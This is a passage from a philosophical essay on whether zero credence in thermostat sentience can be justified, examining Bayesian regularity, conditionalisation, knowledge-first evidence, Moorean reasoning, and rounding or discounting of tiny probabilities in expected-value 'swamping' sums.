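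The dart example justifies zero credence in some exact claims about thermostats. Someone unsure how much a sentient thermostat would matter could reasonably give zero credence to its having exactly one ten-thousandth of a human's moral weight. They could still give positive credence to its weight being between half and twice that figure, and the swamping sum needs only an average over such ranges.

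The endless run of heads differs in that infinitely many independent tosses must all turn out the same way. Sentience might likewise require many things at once. Suppose it requires a hundred independent features, and a thermostat has an even chance of having each. The thermostat's chance of being sentient is then 1/2^100, or about 8 in 10^31, which is small enough to prevent swamping by a million billion devices but still positive. Only an endless list of features would bring the chance to zero, and none of the theories in the mixture sum has such a list. The permissive theories require very few features, and their terms in the sum stay the same however many features other theories require.

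### Keeping enough regularity

If regularity fails for darts and coins, its defenders need a weaker principle that specifies where it still holds. *A tweak to regularity* (Pruss 2019) approaches this through Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is inversely proportional to the distance between them raised to the power 2. If the exponent differed from 2 by less than 10^-100, no instrument could detect the difference. There are uncountably many such exponents, so most of them must have had a prior probability of zero. Yet it was once rational to believe that the exponent was exactly 2, and measurements could have supported that belief only if its prior probability was positive. A rational person must therefore have favoured 2 in advance, because it makes the theory more elegant.

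Pruss conjectures that the exponents with positive priors are those that mathematicians can specifically define. He proposes that regularity should apply only to hypotheses that we can express. This leaves enough regularity for the hypotheses that scientists test. It also doesn't require infinitesimals. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols, so we can put all the sentences of a language in a single endless list and use the ½, ¼, ⅛ method to give each one a positive real probability.

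Pruss himself raised technical problems with the proposal in the comments below the post. Standard set theory can't define what it is for a number to be definable, and every real number may even be definable. Pruss at one point thought this problem looked fatal, but later found a possible way round it. Taken literally, the proposal also seems to require a positive probability that the dart lands exactly on the centre line, since that outcome is easy to express. But infinitely precise dart throws don't occur in scientific practice, so a principle designed for science could leave them out.

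Thermostat sentience is harder to exempt from regularity. "Thermostats are sentient" is a three-word sentence, and researchers who discuss whether a photodiode has experience are already considering the consciousness part of that claim. Even a version of regularity weak enough to allow for the dart, the coin and the surplus of possible universes would require a positive credence in thermostat sentience, unless thermostat sentience is impossible in the relevant sense.

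## Is it dogmatic to be certain that thermostats are not sentient?

The usual objection to a credence of zero in thermostat sentience is that anyone who holds it seems to have decided in advance that no evidence will change their mind. Someone who gives it one chance in a billion also disbelieves it very firmly, but evidence could still persuade them.

### A credence that evidence can't move

Let S be the claim that thermostats are sentient, and let E be any evidence that a person thought had some chance of turning up. Conditionalisation sets their new credence in S to

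C(S given E) = C(S and E) / C(E)

"S and E" can't be more probable than S alone, so if C(S) is zero, the top of the fraction is zero, and so is the new credence. This is true whatever E is, so the credence stays at zero however many experiments are run.

For a positive credence it is easier to work with odds, which are the credence in a claim divided by the credence in its denial:

new odds = old odds × (probability of E if S is true / probability of E if S is false)

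Suppose someone starts with a credence of one in a billion that thermostats are sentient, then gets evidence that is a million times more likely if they are sentient than if they aren't. Their credence rises to about one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 99.9%.

| Starting credence | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|
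| One in a billion (10^-9) | About 0.001 | About 0.999 |
| One in a trillion (10^-12) | About one in a million | About 0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |

Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that a person is unsure of, such as the colour of a cloth seen by candlelight. The new credence in S is an average of the credence in S given E and the credence in S given not-E, weighted by how confident the person now is in E and in not-E. If the credence in S started at zero, both conditional credences are zero, and so is their average. As Easwaran notes, Jeffrey's rule relies on the same conditional credences, so it makes no difference to this argument.

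Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, complains that someone who starts with zero credence in some propositions and learns by conditionalising would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Elsewhere, in a remark Tang quotes, he compares this to a firm resolve never to change one's mind. Brian Skyrms made the same charge by asking how a proposition with a prior probability of zero could ever come to have any other.

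Lewis accepts that some beliefs can resist evidence. He imagines someone who is sure that a coin is fair, although 86 of its last 100 tosses landed heads. As long as they remain sure, they should give the next toss an even chance of heads, because the record matters only as evidence about whether the coin is fair. But if a reliable witness then tells them that the toss landed heads, they should believe it. Someone who denies thermostat sentience can likewise ignore a good deal of evidence, such as a thermostat's friendly recorded voice, but giving sentience zero probability commits them to ignoring all other evidence for it too.

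Lewis also defines a reasonable starting point as one from which a person who always conditionalised on their total evidence would reach reasonable beliefs, whatever experiences they had. So the charge of dogmatism depends on whether any possible course of experience would lead a reasonable person to take thermostat sentience seriously.

### What zero implies for theories of consciousness

That course of experience needn't include any thermostats. Let T be a theory of consciousness which implies that thermostats are sentient. Since S is true whenever T is, T can't be more probable than S. Anyone who gives S zero credence must therefore give T zero credence too, and no later evidence can raise their credence in T.

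Suppose that, in experiments on people, T correctly predicts when a faint image becomes visible, which patients dream under anaesthesia and which brain injuries end consciousness. If twenty independent results are each ten times as likely on T as on its rivals, together they multiply the odds on T by 10^20. Someone who initially gave T a probability of one in a billion would now be almost certain of it, but someone who started at zero because T implies that thermostats are sentient would still give it no credence, even though it would be the best-tested theory of human consciousness.

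They can still accept the experiments by believing a theory T* that is the same as T for people but on which thermostats feel nothing. T and T* predict the same results in every human experiment, so the experiments can't change the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 10^-4 in T* and 10^-9 in T, and the experiments then eliminate every other theory. Their credence in T* rises to 0.99999, while their credence in T rises only to about one in 100,000. So even someone with an open mind about T might never come to believe it from human experiments.

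However, their credence in T has still risen ten-thousandfold. In the earlier example of a million billion devices, this raises the expected weight due to T from 100 humans to a million. The person who started at zero has learned just as much about people, but their credence in T is still zero.

Whether T* is a reasonable theory depends on the reason for its exception. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue has a general reason, which would also exclude many other devices. If the only reason is that thermostats obviously feel nothing, T* resembles a law of gravity that exempts one planet nobody has visited. A person with zero credence in S must prefer T* to T in either case, however much simpler T is.

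Some people who deny thermostat sentience would accept this. A type-A materialist who thinks the meaning of "sentient" excludes thermostats can say T's proponents misuse the word. But many people who call thermostat sentience absurd probably mean only that they are very confident it is false, and would be surprised to learn that they had ruled out a theory of the human brain.

Anyone unsure which group they belong to can ask what they would think if the best-confirmed theory of human consciousness turned out to imply that thermostats are sentient. Suppose they would then give S a credence of 1 per cent, and they think there is one chance in a million of this happening. Their present credence in S must be at least

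0.01 × 0.000001 = 10^-8

or one in a hundred million. Someone who would budge at all in a situation that they think could arise doesn't have a credence of zero, whatever they say.

### If no observation could count

A defender of assigning zero probability may reply that the stubbornness does no harm, because no observation of a thermostat could reveal that it is sentient. A sentient thermostat and a non-sentient one would switch on the heater at the same temperature.

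Easwaran presents a general reply of this kind as a dilemma. If people can learn things to which they gave zero credence, then learning one of them can raise other credences from zero. If they can't, as with the exact landing point of a dart, it isn't stubborn to keep giving such things zero credence. Lewis's other reason for regularity was that conditional credences should always be defined. Pruss (2021), in *On two arguments for Bayesian regularity*, makes the related point that this is no reason to forbid zero credence in an event on which nobody would ever conditionalise. "Thermostats are sentient" seems to be such a case, since nobody expects to observe that it is true and update on it.

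But evidence can bear on a claim that nobody can observe directly. No one has visited the centre of the Earth, yet geologists inferred from earthquake waves that the inner core is solid. Someone who had given a solid core zero credence and dismissed the earthquake records would have been stubborn in the way Lewis describes. Experiments on people could similarly support a claim about thermostats, through a theory that covers both. The dart case is different, because no theory we could test would make one exact landing point likely.

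The defender can reply that no human experiment can tell T and T* apart. That limits how much such experiments could show, but the defender must also be certain that no other kind of evidence will ever distinguish T from T* to conclude that nothing is lost by being certain. Surgeons might one day connect a simple device to someone's brain so closely that the person could report whether its states added anything to their experience. Philosophers would dispute what the report showed, but it would still be odd to be certain today that it could show nothing.

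### Conditional probabilities without the ratio

The learning problem depends on the assumption that a conditional credence is a ratio of two unconditional ones. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek (2003) argues that conditional probability is the more basic notion. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a perfectly spherical Earth. The probability that it lies on the equator is zero, because the equator has no area. But if it does lie there, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. The ratio can't give this answer, because it is zero divided by zero.

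Hájek proposes to take conditional probability as basic and define the ordinary probability of a claim as its probability given something that must be true. This makes it possible to update on evidence that had a probability of zero. Tang points out that a person could then lose a credence of 1 by conditionalising, and they could raise a credence of zero in the same way.

The approach keeps the rule that connects the two kinds of probability:

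C(S and E) = C(S given E) × C(E)

If C(S) is zero, both sides are zero, so C(S given E) is zero for any E that had positive credence. A person's credence in S can then rise above zero only if they learn something else to which they gave zero credence.

Hájek's proposal helps with thermostats no more than an infinitesimal credence did, because people give the possible results of brain experiments ordinary credences in advance. An exact value of a continuous quantity might have had zero credence, but real instruments report rounded values, which have positive credence. Even a thermostat begging for mercy would have had some prior credence, because someone might have installed a speaker in it as a prank. The proposal therefore lets a person recover from a zero credence in principle, but not by learning from any evidence they thought might turn up.

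They could avoid that by giving zero credence to every experimental result that would favour T. But they would then be certain about experimental results as well as about thermostats, and one ordinary experiment could prove them wrong.

### Revising the starting point

People also change their minds because someone thinks of a new theory, and conditionalisation doesn't cover such changes. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn 2015) drops the usual assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those a person is already considering. Its "open-minded Bayesianism" includes a catch-all hypothesis for everything else, with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. When a new theory appears, the person splits the catch-all into the new theory and a smaller catch-all.

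Someone in 2003 might have considered only theories that exclude thermostats, and kept some credence in a catch-all for theories they hadn't thought of. When Tononi introduced integrated information theory the next year, they could have moved some of that credence to it, and so given some credence to thermostat sentience. This probably wouldn't have been a recovery from zero. The catch-all already covered theories that allow thermostat sentience, so their earlier credence in it had no exact value. Someone today who has considered integrated information theory and panpsychism and given both zero can't use this method, because those theories are no longer in the catch-all.

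A less formal reply is that people can simply abandon a credence of zero once it looks foolish. Lewis allows for this, since he assumes only that conditionalising is one reasonable way to learn. Skyrms also thought that some changes of belief might need other rules, though he wanted epistemology, not the mathematics, to decide which. But Lewis suggests that when conditionalising seems wrong, the reason may always be that the person needs one departure from ideal rationality to make up for another. Someone who starts with zero credence in S, then drops the usual rule because the evidence makes that credence look foolish, fits this suggestion well.

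However, critics of assigning zero probability face a similar problem. Hájek points out that anyone who conditionalises on a piece of evidence becomes certain of it. If the butler's passport stamp turns out to be forged, conditionalisation can't restore the detective's suspicion of him. Everyone who uses the rule therefore needs some other way to revise certainties, not just people who are certain that thermostats aren't sentient.

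If people can lose certainty as well as gain it, a credence of zero need not be permanent, though it does need some initial justification.

### Certainty as a result of knowledge

Timothy Williamson holds in *E = K, but what about R?* that a person's total evidence is all the truths they know. The probability of a claim on their evidence is its probability given all those truths. If someone knows that thermostats feel nothing, that fact is part of their evidence. The probability of thermostat sentience on their evidence is therefore zero, for the same reason that the probability of tails is zero given that the coin landed heads.

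In *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence*, Williamson argues that ordinary evidence can raise the probability of a conclusion to 1. Jeffrey Dunn had objected that if the probability of a conclusion given the evidence was 0.9, learning the evidence should raise it only to 0.9. Williamson replies that the probability changes twice. Suppose you wake and see light coming through the curtains, which raises the probability that the sun has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. A moment later you conclude that it has risen. If conditions are favourable, you now know this, so it is part of your evidence and its probability is 1.

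The same account could apply to thermostats. Someone learns that a thermostat contains a sensor and a switch, which makes it very improbable that it feels anything, and then concludes that it feels nothing. If that conclusion is knowledge, they now give thermostat sentience zero probability, even though they didn't at the start.

Williamson also avoids the learning problem. He holds that probabilities on one's evidence can change in ways other than conditionalisation, because people can lose knowledge. If a permissive theory of sentience had a run of successes, someone might lose their knowledge that thermostats feel nothing, and the probability of thermostat sentience on their evidence would then rise above zero. So a person can give thermostat sentience zero probability now without resolving to do so whatever they learn later.

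Under the theory, merely being sure of something does not make that certainty rational. Two people can both be certain that thermostats feel nothing when only one of them knows it. Williamson discusses Holocaust deniers, who may be consistent and entirely convinced but have no evidence for their claim.

The difficulty is showing that anyone knows thermostats are not sentient, since a true belief isn't always knowledge. In an example of Dunn's that Williamson discusses, a crowd learns from white smoke above the Sistine Chapel that the cardinals have elected a new pope. If a disaffected guard had let off the smoke, thinking the election was still in progress, the crowd would have been right by luck and would not have known. Someone who concludes that a thermostat feels nothing because it has no face might similarly be right by luck. To know it, they would probably need reasons connected to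 what sentience requires, and researchers don't agree on what that is.

Williamson also stresses that people can recognise things without being able to say how. He describes seeing a vaguely familiar woman and realising minutes later that she was John's sister. Perhaps people recognise that an object is insentient as directly as they recognise a face. But we get better at recognising faces because we sometimes greet the wrong person and find out, whereas nobody has ever found out whether they were right about a thermostat.

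A person may also be unable to tell whether they know something. A zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra mistakenly believes that he knows he saw a zebra. Similarly, if thermostats feel nothing, their sentience may have zero probability on the evidence of someone who denies it. If thermostats are sentient, the probability on that person's evidence is positive, because nobody can know something false. The person might notice no difference between the two cases.

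Williamson admits that this looks like a problem, since people want evidence to guide them. He answers that every theory of evidence has the same problem, including those that limit evidence to a person's own mental states, because people often misjudge those too. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone decide what probability to use in the swamping sum. They can use zero if they know that thermostats feel nothing, but they are still trying to work out whether they know that.

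The appeal to knowledge would also apply beyond thermostats. If an engineer knows that a dam is sound, and the probability that it will burst is therefore zero, she has no expected-value reason to pay even a little for a second inspection. Some philosophers would answer that whether a person knows or believes something depends on the stakes, but then a million billion possible victims might count as high stakes too.

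### The Moorean argument

Many people would say that they don't need a theory of evidence to be sure about thermostats. The philosopher G. E. Moore took this attitude to scepticism about the external world. He was more certain that he was holding a pencil than he was of any premise in the sceptic's argument, so he rejected a premise. A Moorean argument about thermostats runs:

1. Theory T implies that thermostats are sentient.
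2. Thermostats are not sentient.
3. So T is false.

A supporter of T can reverse the argument and infer from T that thermostats are sentient. The Moorean replies that the second premise is far more credible than T. This reply seems right for every current permissive theory, since none has anything like the experimental record imagined for T.

But being more certain of one thing than of another isn't the same as being completely certain of it. Suppose someone is 99.9999 per cent sure that thermostats feel nothing and has given T a credence of one in a thousand. Those credences conflict, because T can't be more probable than thermostat sentience. If the person resolves the conflict in Moore's way, they lower their credence in T to one in a million or less, but the comparison gives them no reason to lower it to zero. For the argument to justify zero credence in T, they would have to be absolutely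 certain of its second premise, which is the attitude they were trying to defend.

The Moorean could argue against the regularity principle instead. It is arguably more obvious that a sensible person may be certain that thermostats are not sentient than that nobody may be certain of anything that could be false. The dart and the endless run of heads also make the principle doubtful. Even if this argument works, it shows only that no general rule forbids assigning zero probability. A person who gives some credence to a permissive theory still has a positive term in the mixture sum, because the sum does not depend on the regularity principle.

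The comparison with Moore's pencil is also weak. Moore would have noticed if he had dropped the pencil, except in a scenario such as a dream or a demon's deception. But if thermostats were sentient, everything would still look the same to us. Our feeling that thermostat sentience is absurd can hardly have come from contact with what thermostats experience, so we would probably have it whether or not they were sentient. In the odds formula, evidence that is equally likely either way multiplies the odds by one, so the feeling doesn't lower the probability that thermostats are sentient. The case against thermostat sentience therefore has to come from theories about what sentience requires.

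A Moorean can fairly answer that we would also believe in the external world if a demon were deceiving us. If that were enough to destroy knowledge, nobody would know that they weren't being deceived. So the fact that we would believe the same thing about thermostats if we were wrong doesn't prove that we lack knowledge. But it does mean that we can't support a claim to knowledge by pointing to how sure we feel.

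### No agreed test and no agreed theory

People can eventually check most other things they feel sure about, but researchers have no independent way to check whether thermostats are sentient. Researchers who study consciousness usually rely on people's reports. They can find out which patterns of brain activity go with reported experience, then look for those patterns in patients who can't speak. They can extend this method, with decreasing confidence, to monkeys, birds and perhaps insects. They can't extend it to thermostats, which give no reports and have no brain to compare with ours. If a theory implies that thermostats aren't sentient, researchers can test what it implies about people, but those tests don't independently confirm its conclusion about thermostats.

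People have also been wrong when they confidently denied sentience. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns felt pain as adults do. Babies have far more in common with adults than thermostats do, so this mistake isn't evidence that thermostats feel anything. But the doctors could discover their mistake, because babies cried, their stress hormones rose and they recovered better with proper pain relief. We would have no comparable evidence if we were wrong about thermostats.

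Specialists disagree about whether any simple device is conscious, which is another reason to doubt that anyone knows. Learning about this dispute can't change the mind of someone who has zero credence in thermostat sentience and conditionalises, since they always thought that experts might disagree. Everyone else should give the dispute some weight.

Disagreement doesn't always undermine knowledge. Holocaust denial doesn't stop historians from knowing that the Holocaust happened, because the deniers disregard a great mass of public evidence. But in the dispute about consciousness, the two sides have largely the same data about brains and disagree about which features of a brain matter. Someone who claims to know that the permissive side is wrong needs a reason to think that it has made a mistake, and would beg the question by citing only its conclusion about photodiodes.

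This dispute is mostly about consciousness, which gives an advantage to someone who is certain only that thermostats aren't sentient. They can concede that a thermostat may have some faint experience and deny only that the experience is pleasant or unpleasant. But to be certain of this, they would need to know what makes an experience feel good or bad, and researchers have no agreed theory of that either.

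## May a very small credence be rounded to zero?

Someone can admit that they don't know thermostats lack sentience and still doubt that the remaining chance has any particular size. If they can't distinguish a very small credence from zero, either by judgement or from the evidence, they may feel entitled to use zero. This is credence rounding. Unlike claiming certainty, it doesn't require them to know what sentience depends on.

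### The case for rounding

Hardly anyone could say how holding a credence of one in a trillion would differ from holding a credence of one in a googol (10^-100), and no known fact about thermostats favours either. Yet in the swamping sum, the choice between them determines whether people or devices come first. In the earlier example with 10^21 devices, the first credence gives the devices the expected weight of 100,000 humans, and the second gives them 10^-83 of one human.

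We can calculate that a fair coin has a 1/2^40 chance, or about one in a trillion, of landing heads forty times in a row. Rethink Priorities' report *An epistemic defense of rounding down* separates low objective probabilities like this one from low subjective ones, which express a person's own uncertainty. The probability that a thermostat is sentient is subjective, since nobody has a record of how often devices of some kind turn out to be sentient. The report argues that evidence is often too coarse to fix a definite probability for something very unlikely, and that in some such cases we have good reason to round down to zero. Similarly, a kitchen scale that weighs to the nearest gram reads zero for a grain of salt.

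This argument is better when it is based on the evidence rather than on what people can feel. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson's paper *In defence of fanaticism* cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. The jurors missed a difference that an innocent defendant has good reason to care about. So if the evidence supports one credence over another, people's inability to feel the difference is a poor reason to treat the two alike.

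Julia Staffel's work on limited thinkers suggests another defence of rounding. Human beings can't have ideally rational credences, but *Unsettled Thoughts* (Staffel 2018) argues that it is still better to be less irrational, because the resulting credences are generally more accurate and guide action better. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of the book, says she defends the claim that non-ideal thinkers should try to approximate the ideal. If the ideal credence in thermostat sentience is one in a trillion, zero looks like an excellent approximation, since it is off by only a trillionth.

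How good the approximation is depends on what the credence is used for. Rounding changes the fair price of a bet with a $1,000 prize by a billionth of a dollar, but it changes the expected weight of the interests of 10^21 devices by the equivalent of 100,000 humans. Staffel's reason for approximating the ideal therefore supports rounding only when the credence is not multiplied by a very large number.

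Someone who has to round a very small credence could also round it up. Suppose they can't distinguish any credences below one in a million. They could replace them all with zero, or with one in a million, as one method of scoring forecasts does. Rounding to the nearest value would favour zero only if they knew their credence was below one in two million, which by assumption they can't tell. A million billion devices would get no weight if the credence were rounded down, and the weight of 100,000 humans if it were rounded up.

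Nicholas Smith argues that decision rules must allow limited agents a margin of error. Everyone agrees that an agent may ignore outcomes with zero probability, so on one reading of his argument, an agent may also ignore any outcome whose probability is within some small margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule needs a margin of error too. If the first margin is one in a million, the agent should also be allowed to ignore a probability of two in a million, then three in a million, and so on, until they may ignore everything. People who defend rounding because nobody can tell neighbouring credences apart face the same problem. They can avoid it by rounding only once, from the credence they first arrived at, but this requires them to have formed a credence before rounding.

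### Rounding before adding

Suppose a person considers ten thousand rival theories on which thermostats are sentient, and gives each a credence of one in a million. At most one of the theories is true, so the credence that one of them is true is

10,000 × 10^-6 = 0.01

If the person now rounds every credence below one in a hundred thousand to zero, all ten thousand theories get zero credence, and their combined credence falls from 1 per cent to zero. In the example of a million billion devices, that 1 per cent gave the devices the expected weight of a billion humans.

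The person's other credences add up to only 0.99, so they must scale them up to total 1. They end up certain that no such theory is true, although they started out thinking there was a 1% chance that one was.

This problem can arise with far fewer than ten thousand theories. Integrated information theory has had several versions, and a careful reader could divide it further. Suppose someone rounds a credence of one in a million to zero, but not one in ten thousand. If they treat integrated information theory as one theory and give it a credence of one in ten thousand, they keep that credence. If they split it equally among a hundred versions, each gets one in a million, and they round them all to zero. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises this objection to rules that ignore improbable states of the world, because what a person does under such a rule depends on how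 they describe the world.

The obvious fix is to add up every term in the mixture sum and round only the total. In the example, the total is 0.01, so the person would keep it. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes something similar for a prize drawn at random from the numbers between 0 and 1, where each exact prize has a probability of zero but groups of neighbouring prizes have probabilities large enough to count.

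But the person also has to decide which possibilities to combine before rounding. They could consider thermostats alone, all simple devices, or everything simpler than an insect. Suppose they have a credence of one in a million in the sentience of each of a hundred kinds of device, with an unrelated reason for each. The chance that at least one kind is sentient is then about one in ten thousand, which is too large to round to zero, even though the credence for each kind is small enough.

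The same thing happens with everyday risks. A post called "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" roughly estimates that crossing a road once without looking both ways carries an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who rounds that to zero and crosses that way once a day for seventy years would run a total risk of about 18 per cent.

### Rounding before multiplying

The order of steps matters again when we multiply by the number of devices. Suppose the credence is one in a million, the cutoff is one in a hundred thousand, and the devices would have the combined moral weight of 10^11 humans if they were sentient. Rounding first gives 0 × 10^11, which is zero. Multiplying first gives the equivalent of 100,000 humans, which is too many to round to zero. Rounding first is like weighing one grain of salt on a kitchen scale, reading zero, and concluding that a million grains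 weigh nothing.

People who do long calculations by hand keep spare digits until the end for this reason. Rounding a credence to zero can cause an error of up to r × w × N, where r is the cutoff, w is the weight of each device and N is the number of devices. The table uses a cutoff (r) of one in a hundred thousand and a weight (w) of one ten-thousandth of a human.

| Number of devices | Largest error from rounding first | Cutoff that keeps the error below one human |
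|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.001 of a human | One in a hundred |
| 10^15 | 1 million humans | One in a hundred billion |
| 10^21 | 1 trillion humans | One in a hundred quadrillion |

Rounding is harmless with a million devices, but with 10^15 the person can safely round only credences below one in a hundred billion. To use that cutoff, they must be able to tell that their credence is below it, but the case for rounding began from the claim that people can't make such fine distinctions.

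A defender of rounding can reply that multiplying first gives false precision. If the credence of one in a million was a guess, then the figure of 100,000 humans is that guess multiplied by a hundred billion. This is a good reason to distrust the figure, but it leaves the expected weight of the devices unknown and possibly large.

### Ranges of credence

Someone who doesn't know what their credence should be can use a range instead of a single number, such as one in a trillion to one in a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. For a million billion devices, the expected weight would then range from a tenth of a human to 100,000 humans. The range represents the person's ignorance better than zero does, because zero is a definite answer and is lower than any figure in the range.

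Some people may want a range of credences that includes zero. They might think it reasonable to be completely confident that thermostats aren't sentient, but also reasonable to have a credence of one in a million that they are. They update the range by conditionalising every credence in it. The table shows how the range changes after they receive evidence that is a million times more likely if thermostats are sentient than if they aren't, and again after a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength.

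| Starting range | After one piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion to one in a million | One in a million to about one half | About one half to 0.999999 |
| Zero to one in a million | Zero to about one half | Zero to 0.999999 |

Evidence for sentience raises the top of the second range but not the zero at the bottom, so the person becomes less and less decided as evidence comes in. Removing zero from the range barely helps. If the range contains every credence above zero, up to one in a million, each credence satisfies the regularity principle. But the range has no lower bound above zero, so evidence of any finite strength leaves some credences as close to zero as you like.

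The actions that a range of credences permits depend on the decision rule. Suppose a precaution would do as much good as helping a billion humans if thermostats are sentient, and the money could otherwise help 100 humans. The precaution has the higher expected value if the credence is above one in ten million. A range from zero to one in a million includes credences above and below that figure.

Under a permissive rule, the person may choose any option that is best at one or more credences in the range, so they may take the precaution or refuse it. If the money could help 2,000 humans instead, they must refuse, because even at a credence of one in a million the precaution is worth only as much as helping 1,000. If the precaution is free, it is better at every credence except zero, where the two options tie.

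Under this rule, someone whose range includes zero never has to pay for a precaution, however many devices there are. The same is true if the range excludes zero but has no positive floor, because it always contains a credence too small to justify the cost. But someone whose range has a floor of one in a trillion does have to pay once there are enough devices. If the precaution would do as much good as helping 10^15 humans, assuming the devices are sentient, the person must take it whenever the money could otherwise help fewer than 1,000 humans.

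So ignorance of the right figure can protect someone from swamping without a credence of zero, but only if their evidence sets no floor under their credence. Many people's judgements do set one. Someone who wouldn't put any of the three inputs to the mixture sum below one in ten thousand has a floor of one in a trillion. Having no floor also has a drawback, because no finite amount of evidence could ever oblige such a person to spend a cent on thermostats.

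The permissive rule also lets the person make the choice that critics of swamping object to. With enough devices, a credence of one in a million supports prioritising the devices over all of humanity, and someone whose range includes that credence may act on it. The rule permits them to choose otherwise, but critics who think prioritising the devices would be wrong will want it forbidden.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive should ask for no more than something like this permission. Fanaticism requires people to give up any certain good for a chance of a better one, however tiny the chance, provided the better one is good enough. The opposite view requires people to limit the weight they give to small shifts in probability, however much is at stake. Tarsney proves that this requirement conflicts with three plausible principles: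 that preferences don't run in a circle, that any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal principle about preferring options with better results. He suggests that people who reject fanaticism should instead favour a view on which they may have no settled preference between a certain good and a tiny chance of a far better one.

Swamping returns under a more cautious rule that compares options by their worst expected result on any credence in the range. In the example where the money could help 100 humans, taking the precaution loses the equivalent of 100 humans whatever the credence. Refusing it loses nothing if the credence is zero, but the equivalent of 1,000 humans if it is one in a million. The cautious person therefore takes the precaution, and would give up more for it if there were more devices.

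### Keeping the credence and ignoring it

A discounting rule changes how a person makes decisions but not their credence. Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends treating very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever is at stake. Suppose one person rounds a one-in-a-million credence in thermostat sentience to zero, while another keeps it but ignores it under a discounting rule. Today they make the same choices about thermostats. But strong enough evidence could later raise the second person's credence until it affected their decisions, while the first person's would stay at zero.

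Sebo and Long (2023), in *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, argue that any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious deserves some moral consideration, and that some AI systems will reach that threshold by 2030. They treat consciousness as a stand-in for moral standing. They argue for taking low chances seriously because people already do so elsewhere. Driving drunk is wrong because of a small risk of an accident, and many people would object to a particle collider that might create a black hole and swallow the planet.

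Sebo and Long deliberately set a high threshold to avoid being accused of favoring their own conclusion, and they say that their actual threshold is much lower. Citing a survey by Monton, they report that philosophers generally put the threshold between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. Kosonen (2022) explains the origins of some of these figures in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. The Comte de Buffon chose one in ten thousand because it was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks the threshold can reasonably vary from person to person.

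| Threshold | Proposed by | Credence of one in 20,000 | Credence of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Sebo and Long, for the sake of argument | Below | Below |
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | Below | Below |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | Above | Below |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | Above | Above |

The mixture sum gave an illustrative credence of one in 20,000 that thermostats are sentient, which Buffon would ignore but Condorcet would not. Sebo and Long claim that beings above their threshold deserve consideration, but they leave open whether people may neglect beings below it, so they shouldn't be cited as a reason to ignore this credence.

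They also leave open how much consideration a being above the threshold deserves. Under one version of the precautionary principle, people should assume that any non-negligible harm will happen, while under the expected value principle they should multiply the harm by its probability. If a million billion devices each had exactly a one in a thousand chance of sentience, the first principle would give them the weight of 100 billion humans and the second the weight of 100 million. If the chance were slightly lower, a discounter who used the same threshold would give them no weight.

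Sebo's *The Moral Circle* has a chapter called "If you might matter, we should assume you do". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that he means this literally. They think a one in a trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming the harm will happen. Some possible harms also exclude each other, so nobody can consistently assume them all. Taken literally, the title would make swamping worse, because a device with the slightest chance of mattering would count as if it certainly did.

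### Is rounding just discounting under another name?

Kosonen describes the simplest discounting rule as first conditionalising on the assumption that very improbable outcomes won't happen, and then maximising expected utility. The discounter therefore calculates with the same zero that the rounder believes, but returns to the earlier credence after making the choice. A rounder who keeps a note of the original one in a million, in case evidence turns up, is doing the same thing. If they throw the note away, zero really is their credence, and they can no longer learn from the evidence.

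The reason for rounding matters too. Suppose someone who is just curious puts the chance of thermostat sentience at one in a million, then lowers it to zero after learning how many thermostats there are. The number of thermostats isn't evidence about whether they feel anything, so this person has changed a belief to make a decision more comfortable.

Kosonen discusses a similar response to the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize, which starts at $2, doubles with every extra toss. The expected prize is infinite, and some people avoid the resulting paradoxes by giving zero probability to ever being offered the game. Kosonen calls this ad hoc, because credences should respond only to evidence and other reasons that bear on the truth.

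She considers the reply that the case for ordinary Bayesian rules also relies on bad consequences, such as losing money to a Dutch book. But those losses are a sign of inconsistent beliefs, and she finds it hard to see what inconsistency the St. Petersburg paradoxes would reveal. Swamping reveals no obvious inconsistency either, since a credence of one in a million in thermostat sentience doesn't contradict the belief that there are a million billion devices.

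Rounding a credence to zero for lack of evidence can differ from discounting if it is done consistently. An engineer who estimates from failure records that a dam has a one in a million risk of bursting has good evidence for that figure and so no reason to round it, whereas a discounter whose threshold is above one in a million would ignore the risk. The rounder should also be willing to round badly supported credences they would like to keep, such as a vague one in a million hope that their favourite charity will transform the world. Someone who rounds only their credence in thermostat sentience, and only when the total looks alarming, is discounting.

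### Which objections to discounting apply to rounding?

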